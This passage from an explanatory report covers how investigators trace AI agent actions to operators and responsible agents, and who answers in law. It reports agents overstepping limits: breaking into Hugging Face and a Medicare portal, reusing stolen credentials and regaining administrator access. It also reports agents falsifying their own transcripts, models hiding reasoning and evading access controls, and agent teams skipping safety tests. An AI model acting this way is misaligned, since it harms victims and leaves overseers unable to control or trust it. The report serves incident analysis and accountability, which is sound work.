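Suppose every record is accurate. Marta owns 30% of the contractor, the register lists her, and the bank has checked her passport, but she has never heard of the iced-coffee report. She can tell the investigator who manages the contractor, and a court may be able to compel her to help, but her entry in the register isn't evidence that she knew about the payment.

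An entry in an ownership register describes a company over months or years, during which thousands of payments may go through the company's account. EU trade reports have a field for the person or algorithm behind each investment decision, but ownership registers have no equivalent. They also don't record whether a company uses AI agents, who operates them, or which of them can spend its money.

Under the third FATF step, when nobody owns or controls enough of a company, the bank records a manager because it needs somebody's name. If an agent at that company then does something harmful, an investigator will see the manager's name first, and the manager could become another of Elish's moral crumple zones.

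### Proposals to close the gap

**Require at least one human.** Knobel wants every company to have a human who lives in the country and is liable when no other human can be found. They would prove their identity in person, for example at a bank or police station, when the company forms and whenever its ownership changes. Online formation would stop until officials have a reliable way to detect faked video. This would deal with circular ownership as well as companies run by AI, but it would be much less convenient for founders, who can register a company in Estonia in under two hours. EU law also requires member states to offer online formation for at least some private companies. The rule would also create a market for people willing to fill this role. Knobel suggests having a licensed professional confirm that the human is real, since professionals could lose their licences, but that wouldn't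 show that the human runs the company.

The Tax Justice Network would extend the definition to anyone who benefits from an AI-run company, especially financially. It cites Colombia, where the right to receive dividends already counts. The EU will partly do this from July 2027, when Article 52 begins to treat a right to 25% or more of the profits as an ownership interest. Counting people who benefit is a sensible way to find the person who told an AI to make money, provided that person collects the money. However, registers would need information on companies' assets, bank accounts and payments, which is expensive to gather and intrusive to keep. The definition would also need a limit, because employees, lenders and customers all benefit from a company.

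**Lowering the threshold** would identify more owners. Open Ownership's *FATF recommendation 24* reports that a 25% threshold can leave many relevant owners undisclosed. At 15%, all five founders would appear. The EU regulation lets the European Commission set lower thresholds for riskier types of company. The Tax Justice Network has proposed identifying at least the 20 largest shareholders or controllers when the usual tests find nobody. Disclosing more names would create more work for companies and reduce small investors' privacy. It also wouldn't identify the person who configured the agent, who may own no part of the company.

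The A-corp registry would connect companies to the keys their agents use, but it needs new law. Banks could take a simpler step now by asking each business customer, when it opens an account, whether software can make payments without a person's approval, who operates that software, and who can stop it. The answers would give an investigator the contractor's name as well as Marta's, but they would go out of date as soon as the customer changed contractors. A bank would most naturally ask again when it rechecks the company's owners, and under FinCEN's February order a US bank might not do that for years.

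## Tracing an unknown agent back to its operator

Banks and ownership registers are useful once an investigator has an account holder to ask about. Some investigators start with little more than the log of a server that carried out unauthorised commands, and the names in it belong to people whose keys the agent found elsewhere. Delegation chains and shared trace numbers are little help here, because an intruding agent has no reason to present them. The investigator has to work from whatever traces the agent left. The immediate aim is to find the operator, who can stop the agent and may hold the rest of the evidence.

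### What each kind of evidence can establish

The table lists the evidence roughly from strongest to weakest.

| Evidence | What it can establish | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The operator's own logs | Which agent acted, on what task and under what instructions | The operator may edit them, withhold them or never have searched them |
| Account records at the model vendor or computing provider | Which customer's account the agent used | The customer may be a reseller or the victim of a theft |
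| Payment details | Who paid for the account | One company may pay for hundreds of unrelated users |
| Reused infrastructure, such as the same server or stolen key in two incidents | That the incidents are connected | The server may be a public service, or may belong to another victim |
| Similar behaviour or text | That the same model, software or task may lie behind both | Thousands of customers can run the same model, and anyone can copy a technique |

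This ranking is hard to use because the party the investigator is trying to find holds the best evidence. In practice, investigators mostly use the weaker evidence to work out whom to ask.

Knowing which model an agent runs on is also not enough to identify its operator. If an investigator could prove from an agent's writing style that it ran on a particular commercial model, the vendor's account records might identify the customer. With an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, there may be no vendor account. The best place to ask would then be the company renting out the computers.

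### The Hugging Face intrusion as an attribution case

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the victim, the operator and the public learned who was responsible in stages.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9–13 July | The agents carry out the actions that Hugging Face later reconstructs |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an attack by an unidentified agent system |
| 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack affected OpenAI's data |
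| 19 July | OpenAI's monitoring flags suspicious activity on its own systems |
| 20 July | The two companies compare evidence and find matches |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly names its own agents |

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) identified the attacker as an autonomous agent system, apparently built on security-research software, based on thousands of actions spread over many short-lived machines. The company couldn't tell which model was involved and suggested either a jailbroken hosted model or an unrestricted open-weight one. Both suggestions were wrong, as the agents were running inside a developer's own test of hacking ability, with some safeguards deliberately switched off.

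OpenAI's technical report describes how an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset on 10 July and passed them to other agents. An investigator who trusted the account names would have wrongly traced the activity to those users, whose only mistake was to leave a key exposed. The July updates to OpenAI's public statement (2026) list four more accounts, on four other services, that the agents used during the incident, including one to relay traffic and another to store data.

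The agents had also taken over an application run by a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company. Modal could have identified that customer accurately, but the customer would have been another victim. According to Hugging Face's later technical timeline, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), responders recovered some of the agents' logs from the application and matched them with records from Hugging Face's own platform.

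Reused infrastructure linked the agents to OpenAI. After the alert on 19 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials in an outside storage account that the agents had been using. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response. Hugging Face had seen the same storage account in its investigation, along with the network name of one of OpenAI's internal services. Because the companies had collected their evidence separately, each match is much stronger than a resemblance between two published descriptions, where one side could have read the other's before reporting its own.

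OpenAI had held relevant records for weeks. Its staff had investigated odd behaviour by agents in the same kind of test on 27 June and again on 5 July. But the company didn't know its agents had breached Hugging Face until a week afterwards (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). On 17 July it was still asking whether it might be a victim. An operator that denies involvement may not have checked its logs, so an investigator should ask which ones it searched and for what dates.

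### Separating one agent from another

Finding the operator didn't show which of its agents had taken which actions. Many of OpenAI's internal workloads shared one credential for the service that supplied software packages, and agents began using that service to exchange messages. In a log that listed only the credential, the agents would have been as hard to tell apart as the programs that shared the café chain's API key. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new workloads in early July, before the main attack, but the broader problem of telling agents apart remained.

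Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions and grouped them into about 6,280 clusters. The actions span just under 108 hours, or roughly one every 22 seconds. The timeline refers to "the agent", in the singular, but the count looked very different from OpenAI's side. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, estimated that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages and about 700 had joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

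They had about 1,300 transcripts, each covering one agent's actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files. To separate the agents, they traced messages back to the transcripts of the agents that wrote and read them. To test whether the collection was complete, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had sent each one. From this they concluded that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant message activity.

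The agents' names for themselves did not reliably identify them. Wijk and colleagues at first thought "PHASEONE" was a stage of a project, but it was an agent's name. It usually referred to a later agent that had adopted a version of an earlier agent's name, so an investigator who searched for the name alone could easily have credited one agent with the work of two. It is also hard to decide which agent mattered most, since hundreds had contributed.

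The review was limited. The three researchers spent six days on OpenAI's premises, where they couldn't search its systems directly and had to request data. OpenAI set the review period as 26 June to 13 July, and almost everything they read dated from 7 July or later. The earlier incidents in training, the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems and the quality of OpenAI's investigation were out of scope. The researchers took no payment, but they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from the report.

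Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified small parts of at least 7% of the transcripts. The cases they found were obvious, and they couldn't exclude subtler ones. The best check on any disputed log is a matching record held by another party, in this case Hugging Face.

### When AI does the investigating

There was too much material to read by hand in the time available, so Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to analyze it. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models involved in the attack, although it ran only about 5% of the agents there. The analysis agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and they tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent they were reading about. The researchers also couldn't rule out that the model had deliberately misled them.

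*How good are slop-vestigators* tested how well models investigate agent swarms and found that the best recovered up to 51% of the findings on its marking scheme. OpenAI's models were less likely than others to suggest that a swarm came from a company's internal deployment. This held even when the testers altered the data to make Anthropic look responsible, so the models probably weren't shielding OpenAI in particular. An internal deployment was the correct explanation in the Hugging Face case, and an investigator using only those models might have been slow to consider it.

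The commercial models Hugging Face tried first refused to process the attack data because their safeguards couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. It switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which it ran on its own computers. For an investigation of any size, it seems wise to have models from at least two vendors ready, and to have a person check the passages used to identify the operator.

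### The Medicare portal and the limits of waiting for the operator

In the Medicare case, the operator identified itself, but only after a long delay. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents tabled in Australia's parliament. An internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a Medicare statistics portal early on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after a search of billions of past agent runs. It emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September.

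The email arrived 83 days after the breach and at least 29 days after OpenAI had identified it. It went to an address for tips from the public, and staff first saw it the following afternoon. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office heard about it nine days after the email arrived. The public learned on 24 September that the agent had reached both public and non-public files (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*).

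Services Australia seems to have learned of the breach from OpenAI, the company that caused it. OpenAI had the best evidence throughout, but it was overseas from the agency and among records of billions of other runs. After finding it, OpenAI could have saved the agency several weeks by telling a named official in August.

Transluce, an outside group that studies AI behaviour, searched the public records of a service that scans web addresses. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) reports failed attempts to hack an Australian health statistics site on 20–21 June. Cable, Chiu and colleagues linked these attempts to a group of agents that OpenAI had already acknowledged, based on shared targets, tactics and timing. They thought the activity probably overlapped with the breach the government announced the same day.

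The evidence supports a common operator better than it supports a single agent. According to Information Age, the agent that breached the Medicare portal had tried the health statistics agency first, so its attempt there came no later than 19 June. The attempts in the public records came afterwards, and could have been made by the same agent returning or by other agents on a similar task.

### How far public traces can go

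The strength of a link can vary within one investigation. *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same group, reports more than 200,000 requests to a US Department of Education site on 17 June. More than 10,000 included a tag beginning with "oai", and 99.6% of the tagged requests used settings that matched one question in a public test of web research. The question asked which of four states had the most school counsellors per student reported as a victim of race-related harassment.

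This is good evidence about the task but weaker evidence about the operator, since anyone can type "oai" into a web address or download the test. Google published the test, but that doesn't imply that Google ran the agents. The tag strengthens the case that OpenAI was the operator mainly because the timing and methods also resemble activity that OpenAI has acknowledged.

In a Canadian case, the group had records of 899 requests to the national archives, 13 of which contained attempted attacks. The tactics were again similar, but Cable and colleagues declined to attribute the attempts to OpenAI with confidence, which makes their other attributions more credible.

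Several teams now study these traces, but their agreement can be weaker evidence than it appears. Zenity Labs' *URL Laundering by Rogue Agents* linked most of a set of messages to a known OpenAI swarm by matching destinations, identifiers and some outside services. The identifiers are better evidence than the services, because unrelated agents may well find the same free web tools. Smalley (2026), in *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites*, reports that the forensics firm Asymmetric Security traced OpenAI agents across 55 sites. The firm had started only days earlier, in response to the previous reports. If its analysts used those reports to decide what an OpenAI agent looks like, their findings extend the earlier attribution but don't independently confirm it.

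### Finding one customer behind thousands of accounts

A model vendor has names, payment cards and complete logs, but the names may be false, and one customer may be using thousands of them.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of copying its Claude models through distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's answers. According to Anthropic's post *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, the three had generated more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could produce legitimately, so the pattern is visible only when somebody looks at the accounts together.

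Anthropic described several kinds of evidence linking accounts to their operators. Groups of accounts that it attributed to DeepSeek shared payment methods and sent similar requests in coordinated bursts. It said that request metadata (technical details sent with each request) led to particular DeepSeek researchers, and that in other cases the metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. For MiniMax, it compared the traffic with the company's product plans, and saw nearly half the traffic move to a new Claude model within a day of the model's release. Other companies in the industry had seen some of the same activity.

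Shared cards and synchronised requests suggest that somebody coordinated the accounts, but they don't identify who. Only the metadata and the match with product plans connect a group of accounts to a particular company. Even then, an employee might have acted without approval, so evidence that someone at Moonshot was involved doesn't establish that the company authorised it.

Resellers complicate this further. Anthropic described proxy services that resell access to Claude, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying with unrelated customers' requests. A common payer wouldn't show that one customer was behind all of those accounts, just as a shared funder wouldn't show that one person was behind a group of blockchain wallets. To attribute the copying correctly, a vendor would have to trace it past the reseller to the AI company behind it, without blaming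 that company for other customers' traffic.

OpenAI made a similar accusation that month in a memo to a US congressional committee. It said it had seen accounts associated with DeepSeek employees finding ways around its access restrictions, including through third-party routing services that hid where requests came from.

The three companies Anthropic named did not immediately respond to reporters' requests for comment, but their silence isn't an admission. A useful denial would have to address particular accounts, and Anthropic hadn't published those. Outsiders can compare the alleged timing with the companies' product releases, but they cannot see the traffic. Testing whether a Chinese model writes like Claude wouldn't settle the question, because its developer could have collected Claude's text from the web, where it is widespread. Anthropic also competes with these companies and used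 the episode to argue for export controls on chips. The accusation may still be true, but the public has only one party's detailed summary of the evidence. An independent auditor with access to the account records could add a great deal.

### Checking customers before they cause trouble

Vendors can make such networks harder to set up by checking who their customers are. In 2025, OpenAI began requiring organisations to provide a person's government ID before using some of its models. Each ID can verify one organisation every 90 days, or about four a year. If each of the network's 24,000 accounts had needed its own verified organisation, setting them all up within a year would have required roughly 6,000 people's IDs.

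A reseller could avoid most of the cost of verification by verifying once and serving all its customers through a single account. The vendor would then need the reseller to keep records of its customers, give each one a separate, stable code, and include that code with each of the customer's requests. The code needn't reveal the customer's name, but it would let the vendor block one abusive customer and ask the reseller who it was.

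Anthropic also bars companies that are more than 50% owned by firms from countries where it doesn't offer its services, including China. Enforcing that rule involves tracing ownership as banks do, and in both cases nominees can hide the real owners.

In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers. This matters most for agents running on open-weight models, where the computing account may be the only one linked to a name. But in the Modal case, even the strictest check would have identified only the customer whose application the agents had taken over.

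### Stating how sure the investigator is

An attribution should specify which claim it makes, because "the same agents did both", "the agents ran on this model" and "this company operated them" can each deserve a different level of confidence. The cases in this section suggest a workable scale for that confidence.

| Grade | What justifies it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | The operator's records match details that the victim collected separately | Hugging Face, after 20 July |
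| Probable | Several links to activity whose operator has acknowledged it | The attempts on the Australian health statistics site |
| Possible | Similar tactics and timing, and little else | The attempts on Canada's national archives |
| Unknown | Evidence of an agent, but nothing that singles out an operator | Hugging Face on 16 July |

A rough calculation can guard against overconfidence. Suppose five companies could have run an agent, and each is equally likely at first. The agent used an odd technique that company A's agents always use and that one in ten of the other companies' agents use. The probability that A ran it is:

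0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.71, or 71%

A second clue of the same strength would raise this to 96% if the two were independent, as with links between payment addresses. Two habits that came from the same free software would count as a single clue. The calculation also assumes that the real operator is among the five. Hugging Face's first two guesses about the model show why investigators should leave some probability for an explanation nobody has thought of.

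Statements about what investigators didn't find need the same care. Dubach observes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that finding no bulk extraction in the reviewed logs doesn't mean nothing left the system. Likewise, "no link to company A in the records we searched" is a weaker claim than "company A was not involved", so an honest report lists the records searched.

### Naming the wrong operator or naming none

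A falsely accused company can lose its customers or its accounts, and the search may end while the real agent keeps running. The consequences could be worse between countries. Schneier asked readers to imagine that the Hugging Face agents had come from a Chinese company, and thought the result would be "an international crisis". A mistaken attribution could start the same crisis even if no Chinese agent was involved.

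Failing to identify the operator can also do harm. On 19 July, before OpenAI had connected its agents to the attack, another group of its agents used material left over from the earlier activity to regain administrator access to one of its internal systems. If somebody had identified the operator on 16 July, OpenAI might have shut down the tests in time to prevent this.

In a public accusation, naming the wrong operator is usually worse than failing to name the right one, because a retraction rarely reaches everyone who heard the charge. Privately asking a company to check its logs does it little harm, so missing the right operator becomes the worse error, and even a "possible" link justifies a call. The investigator should first ask the company to preserve its records, and should withhold a few details, such as which stolen keys the agent used. If the company can supply those details from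 its own logs, the attribution no longer depends on resemblance.

Defenders can respond to an incident before they identify the operator. Hugging Face had closed the weakness, replaced the credentials and rebuilt the affected machines before it knew whose agents they were. It then published what it knew without naming the operator.

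## Finding the agent whose decision caused the outcome

Once an investigator knows the operator, they still need to find out which of its agents caused the result, and at which step. A delegation chain shows who authorised each agent, but not whose mistake sent 20,000 cups to the café.

The search for this agent can fail because the log is incomplete, because the log is complete but the step that caused the harm is hard to identify, or because several reasonable steps caused the harm together.

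*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how incomplete logs affect failure attribution. The researchers reviewed 184 failures whose logs contained the agents' outputs but not their inputs, and judged that developers couldn't reliably attribute at least 21% of them. They then collected 220 failures with full records. The best log-reading method found the right step in 30% of these, but only 17% after the researchers removed the agents' inputs and the description of the system. Without inputs, a log shows the order in which agents acted but not what information each one had.

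That method identified the wrong step 70% of the time, even with full records. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that when attribution is weak, a complete log can still be "a precise record attached to the wrong explanation".

### The earliest correction that would have changed the outcome

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) calls a mistake decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success. If several mistakes pass this test, the earliest counts as the cause.

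Suppose Alice's café needs 2,000 cups, which the supplier sells in packs of ten. The planning agent has two sub-agents, one that checks stock and one that buys.

| Step | Agent | What it did | Would correcting this step have fixed the order? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planning agent | Asked how many cups to order | There was nothing to correct |
| 2 | Stock sub-agent | Worked out 2,000 cups but reported "2,000 packs" | Yes |
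| 3 | Planning agent | Passed on the figure of 2,000 packs | Yes, if it had noticed the error |
| 4 | Buying sub-agent | Chose the cheapest supplier | No |
| 5 | Buying sub-agent | Ordered 2,000 packs, or 20,000 cups | Yes, if it had queried the amount |

The buying sub-agent placed the order, so its name is on the record. But the stock sub-agent's decision at step 2 caused the outcome, because that is the earliest point where a correction would have prevented it.

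Chen and colleagues use a different rule, under which the decisive step is the one that makes failure inevitable. A mistake doesn't count as decisive while a later agent still has the job of catching it. If the planning agent had been instructed to compare quantities with last month's orders, the decisive step would be step 3 and the planning agent would be responsible. Applying the two rules to the same log can therefore lead to different agents, so an investigator should say which rule they used. The first rule is more useful for finding where an error began, and Chen and colleagues' rule is more useful for finding which safeguard failed.

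### When no single correction is enough

Now suppose the stock sub-agent reports the right unit but adds 400 cups for hot weather. The planning agent adds 400 for a street festival, and the buying sub-agent adds 400 to qualify for a discount. The café receives 3,200 cups, but its storeroom holds only 2,600.

Removing any one of the three margins leaves 2,800 cups, which is still too many. Removing any two leaves 2,400, which fit. No single correction would have prevented the problem, so this is what Reid and colleagues call diffuse causation.

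Zhang and colleagues' definition is ambiguous here. It corrects a step and then adjusts the later actions "to ensure correctness". Read literally, this means that correcting the stock sub-agent's margin would also remove the two later margins, so the stock sub-agent would take all the blame. If the later agents instead behave as they really did, no step is decisive.

*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) proposes using Shapley values to divide responsibility between steps that interact. A Shapley value averages how much a step adds across the possible combinations of steps. In the cup order, the three equal margins would each get a third of the responsibility. That is a sensible division, but the evidence for the method so far comes from synthetic data.

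### How often AI models find the right step

Reading the log by hand is slow, so investigators would like a model to do it. Zhang and colleagues created Who&When, the first benchmark (a standard set of test cases) for this task. It contains 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems trying to answer practical research questions. Three experts spent about 84 hours in total labelling the responsible agent and step, and were unsure of 15–30% of their labels before they discussed them.

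The researchers then tested whether GPT-4o could find the same answers. The best method for identifying the agent was right 53.5% of the time, while the best method for identifying the step was right only 14.2% of the time. On the longest logs, with more than 90 steps, step accuracy was close to zero.

The verdicts were more useful when combined. Across one system's many failures, every method correctly identified the agent that most often made the decisive error. An operator could use many unreliable verdicts to decide which agent to redesign, even though no single verdict would be good evidence in a dispute over one order.

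Newer models do much better. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them on Who&When.

| Models | Logs | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, best of three methods | Short, up to 10 steps | 54% | 26% |
| GPT-4o, best of three methods | Long | 55% | 9% |
| Five OpenAI and Anthropic models tested in 2026 | Short | 57–67% | 43–52% |
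| Five OpenAI and Anthropic models tested in 2026 | Long | 57–82% | 25–39% |

The 2026 percentages for long logs correspond to a test of only 28 logs, so one log is worth almost four percentage points.

Specialized training can also improve results. *StepFinder* (2026) found that a model trained specifically to locate errors beat general models that were only prompted. *ASCon* (2026) reports the highest figures, 82% for agents and 64% for steps, but they aren't comparable with those in the table because its main tests used different data.

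A model's internal activity may also contain information missing from its answers. Zheng and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of small open-weight models. For one 7-billion-parameter model, the classifier found the right step in 48% of short logs, while the model's own answers were right at most 14% of the time. This method requires labelled failures for training and access to the model's internals.

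A high score can also reflect how people labelled the data. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, tested a rule that always picks the last step, whatever the log contains. It was right 67–96% of the time on three sets of customer-service failures. Most of those agents had given up, and by convention the label goes on the step where they did so. In a larger collection of 596 failures, only 66 had a step that demonstrably made the goal unreachable. On Who&When, the best rules that ignore content score 16% on short logs and 12% on long ones, so the recent results there do reflect some skill.

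### Staged failures and real ones

The agents in these experiments worked on test tasks with known answers, and the model judging them was usually told that the run had failed. Some benchmarks are even more artificial. Who&When Pro, for example, inserts one error into each run, which guarantees a single cause.

An operator investigating a complaint may not know the right answer, or whether an agent made any mistake. In tests by Chen and colleagues, withholding the correct answer reduced step accuracy from 30% to 26%. False accusations are a bigger worry. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (Shen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that mixed ten successful runs in with failed ones. Two of OpenAI's GPT-6 models each reported a mistake in eight of the ten successful runs.

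None of these studies measured accuracy on failures from a working business. Evidence from deployed systems comes mainly from individual investigations, such as the review of the Hugging Face intrusion, where nobody had a known correct answer to check the findings against.

### Rerunning the agents

An investigator can test an explanation directly by replaying the run. They restore the system to the moment before a step, change one action and let the agents continue. If the agents now succeed, the original action may have caused the failure.

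One successful rerun isn't enough to show that the correction worked, because the same agent can behave differently each time it starts from the same point. If the agent would recover without the correction 20% of the time, the chance of five reruns all succeeding by luck is only about 1 in 3,000.

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tests each proposed correction to an agent's action with five reruns, and compares them with a placebo, five reruns with the original action left in place. In one simulated failure, a customer was owed compensation for late deliveries, and the agent's email to the customer was missing or incomplete. Nine of the 13 models tested proposed a better email at step 43. For seven of these, all five reruns succeeded, compared with one in five for the placebo. Another model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, changed the amount of a refund at step 42, and none of its reruns succeeded,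 while the placebo at that step succeeded three times in five. An investigator who made a change at step 42 that made no difference, and reran it only once, could easily have seen a success and blamed the wrong action.

Canale and Soulis acknowledge that a correction can work without identifying the original cause. For example, changing the cup order at step 5 would fix the outcome, but the error began at step 2.

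Shen and colleagues used replay to estimate a coding agent's chance of success at many points in 47 failed runs, restarting the agent from each point. In one run, an ordinary file search at step 6 led the agent to the wrong part of the program, and its successes fell from 9 in 32 reruns to none. Few people reading the log would have called that search a mistake. Four AI judges read the logs and marked 162 steps as the first mistake, but only seven of these were the steps where the agent's chances fell most. At about two-thirds of the marked steps, its chances didn't fall at all.

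Even with only one agent at work, the chance of success fell over several steps in 30 of the 47 runs, with no single step responsible for half the loss. Shen and colleagues could more reliably find the point of no return, after which the agent had little chance of recovering. Knowing that point is probably more useful than identifying one bad step for an operator deciding when to stop and restart an agent.

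Replay also depends on restoring the system accurately. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, restored each of 24 saved states several times. Copies of the same state always matched one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states, and in 20 when tools failed more often. The saved files left out the position in the random number sequence that determined when a tool would fail. Saving that position removed every mismatch. An investigator should therefore first restart the system unchanged and check that it behaves as it did in the original run.

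### Choosing a method

Another way to organise the search is to build a causal graph, a map of which steps depended on which. The software in *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) builds this graph from the log, then works back from the failure. It beat eight other methods on Who&When, but it assumes that each failure has one root cause, and its developers haven't tested it on failures that build up gradually.

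| Method | Cost | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the full log at once | About 17,000 tokens (short pieces of text) per long log with GPT-4o | Names the right agent but the wrong step |
| Judging one step at a time | About 88,000 tokens | Stops at an early mistake before seeing whether it mattered |
| Replay with one step changed | 10 reruns to test one correction, or about 331 to map a whole run | Mistakes luck for a cause, or starts from an inaccurate copy |
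| Causal graph | Building the graph before the search can begin | Follows a connection that the model invented |

Having a model read the log and then replaying only the steps it suspects could save money, but the gains have been small so far. In tests by Chen and colleagues, adding replay raised step accuracy from 30% to 33%. Shen and colleagues estimated that starting from a judge's suggestion would reduce the reruns needed per failure only from 276 to 255, because the suggestion was rarely right.

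For a wrong cup order, reading the log is probably enough to decide what to check next. Replay is worth doing when the loss is large or someone disputes the explanation. It is most practical when one organisation controls every agent, which Reid and colleagues call "singular governance". If the supplier's agent took part in the mistake, the café company can't rerun that agent without the supplier's help.

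### What operators should preserve

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) divides the causes of incidents into three groups. System factors come from how developers built the agent, including its training and standing instructions. Contextual factors include the task, the tools and the information available at the time. Cognitive errors occur when the agent fails to understand, decide or act correctly. A single incident can involve all three, so an agent's bad decision may result from its operator's bad instruction. An investigator can identify these causes only if the operator has kept the right records.

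To test these explanations, Ezell and colleagues call for activity logs, system documentation and access, and information about tools. For the café company's agents, that would mean keeping:

- each agent's inputs, messages and actions, along with any reasoning it wrote down
- the model version, standing instructions and connecting software in use at the time, in a form that an investigator can run
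- each tool's permissions, description, version, errors and usage limits
- saved states for important tasks, including any random settings needed for replay

Tool records are easy to overlook. Ezell and colleagues describe a customer-support agent that sometimes gives generic advice because a usage limit stops it from looking up the customer's orders. The agent would look careless from the conversation alone, but the tool's record would show that it never received the order information.

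A model's written reasoning can be revealing, but an investigator shouldn't assume it is complete or truthful. Ezell and colleagues cite research finding that penalising a model for reasoning about cheating could lead it to hide the behaviour.

### When every agent leaves the problem to another

Even excellent records may not contain a bad step. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same job to a single agent and to a team of nine agents running on the same model. The job was to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The agents could not meet both the target for catching nearly every case and the target for keeping costs down, so they had to balance the two.

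With Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's software than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two.

Much of the gap came from diffusion of responsibility, where each member of a group leaves a problem for someone else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished software, notice that it would miss patients, or try to fix it. The single agent's advantage averaged 24 points across all five models, but shrank to about 4 once the researchers accounted for those three behaviours. The researchers hadn't assigned the behaviours at random, so this statistical analysis doesn't prove cause by itself. On a second task, recommending news articles, the behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model. All five models came from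 Anthropic, so teams built on other companies' models may behave differently.

In a failure like this, blaming one agent can be misleading even if the log is complete. Each of the eight programming agents may have finished its own part correctly. The mistake was not running a test, so no step in the log shows it. Several agents could have prevented the harm by running the test, and blaming the one that could have run it first would be almost arbitrary.

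The way the operator or the managing agent divided the work often explains the outcome better. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) cites a study of more than 1,600 runs in which poor coordination and system design did as much harm as errors by individual models. Replacing one programming agent in the sepsis team probably wouldn't have fixed the fault. Having agents review one another's work didn't reliably help either. The most dependable remedy was to name one agent as safety lead, with authority to change any file, and to give the whole team a written safety specification.

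Naming a lead also makes a later investigation easier, because a particular agent is then responsible for a missed safety check. Before blaming that agent, the investigator should confirm that it could run the finished software and change the other agents' work. A lead without that access would take the blame for failures it could not prevent, like the human approvers in Elish's crumple zones.

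## Deciding who answers in law for the action

A court can decide who pays for a loss even if investigators never find the decision that caused it. The law can assign an agent's act to a person because that person used the agent, regardless of which program made the mistake. Technical evidence matters most when someone denies that the agent was theirs, or when the people behind it disagree about how to share the loss.

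Suppose Alice tells the café company's buying agent to order 10 cartons of cups at $30 each. The agent orders 100 cartons from a supplier's website, so the bill is $3,000 instead of $300. Three sets of rules could apply.

### Three sets of rules for one wrong order

Every US state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model statute, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. UETA calls a program that acts without human review an "electronic agent". Under the Massachusetts version (Massachusetts General Court, *Section 14*), two such programs can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. The café company therefore can't cancel the order just because no human saw the number.

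The supplier still has to prove that the order was the company's act. Under UETA, it can do so in any way, including by showing how reliably a security procedure identifies the sender. The official comments treat a program as its user's tool. If four of the company's programs share a key, that is a serious problem for an investigator but hardly matters to the supplier, because all four belong to the company. The shared key does matter to the supplier if the company claims that a thief had it.

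UETA also has a rule for slips. If Alice herself had typed 100 into the supplier's automated checkout by mistake, and the checkout gave her no chance to correct it, she could cancel, provided she reported the error promptly, dealt with the goods as the supplier reasonably asked, and had not benefited from them. This rule doesn't cover a mistake by the company's own agent. The company would then have to show that the supplier skipped an error check they had both agreed to use, or rely on the ordinary law of mistake. So it can matter a great deal whether Alice or the agent entered the number, and a log produced by impersonation won't show which, because it contains only Alice's name.

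The UN's trade law commission (UNCITRAL) adopted the *Model Law on Automated Contracting* in 2024 for countries to copy into their own law, and published it with a guide (UNCITRAL, 2025). If the parties have agreed on a procedure for attributing an automated action, that procedure applies. Otherwise the action belongs to "the person who uses the system for that purpose". The guide recommends looking for the person with the strongest link to the action, based on factors such as who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. For the cup order, that is probably the café company, even though a contractor runs the agent. The unexpected result does not change who the action belongs to.

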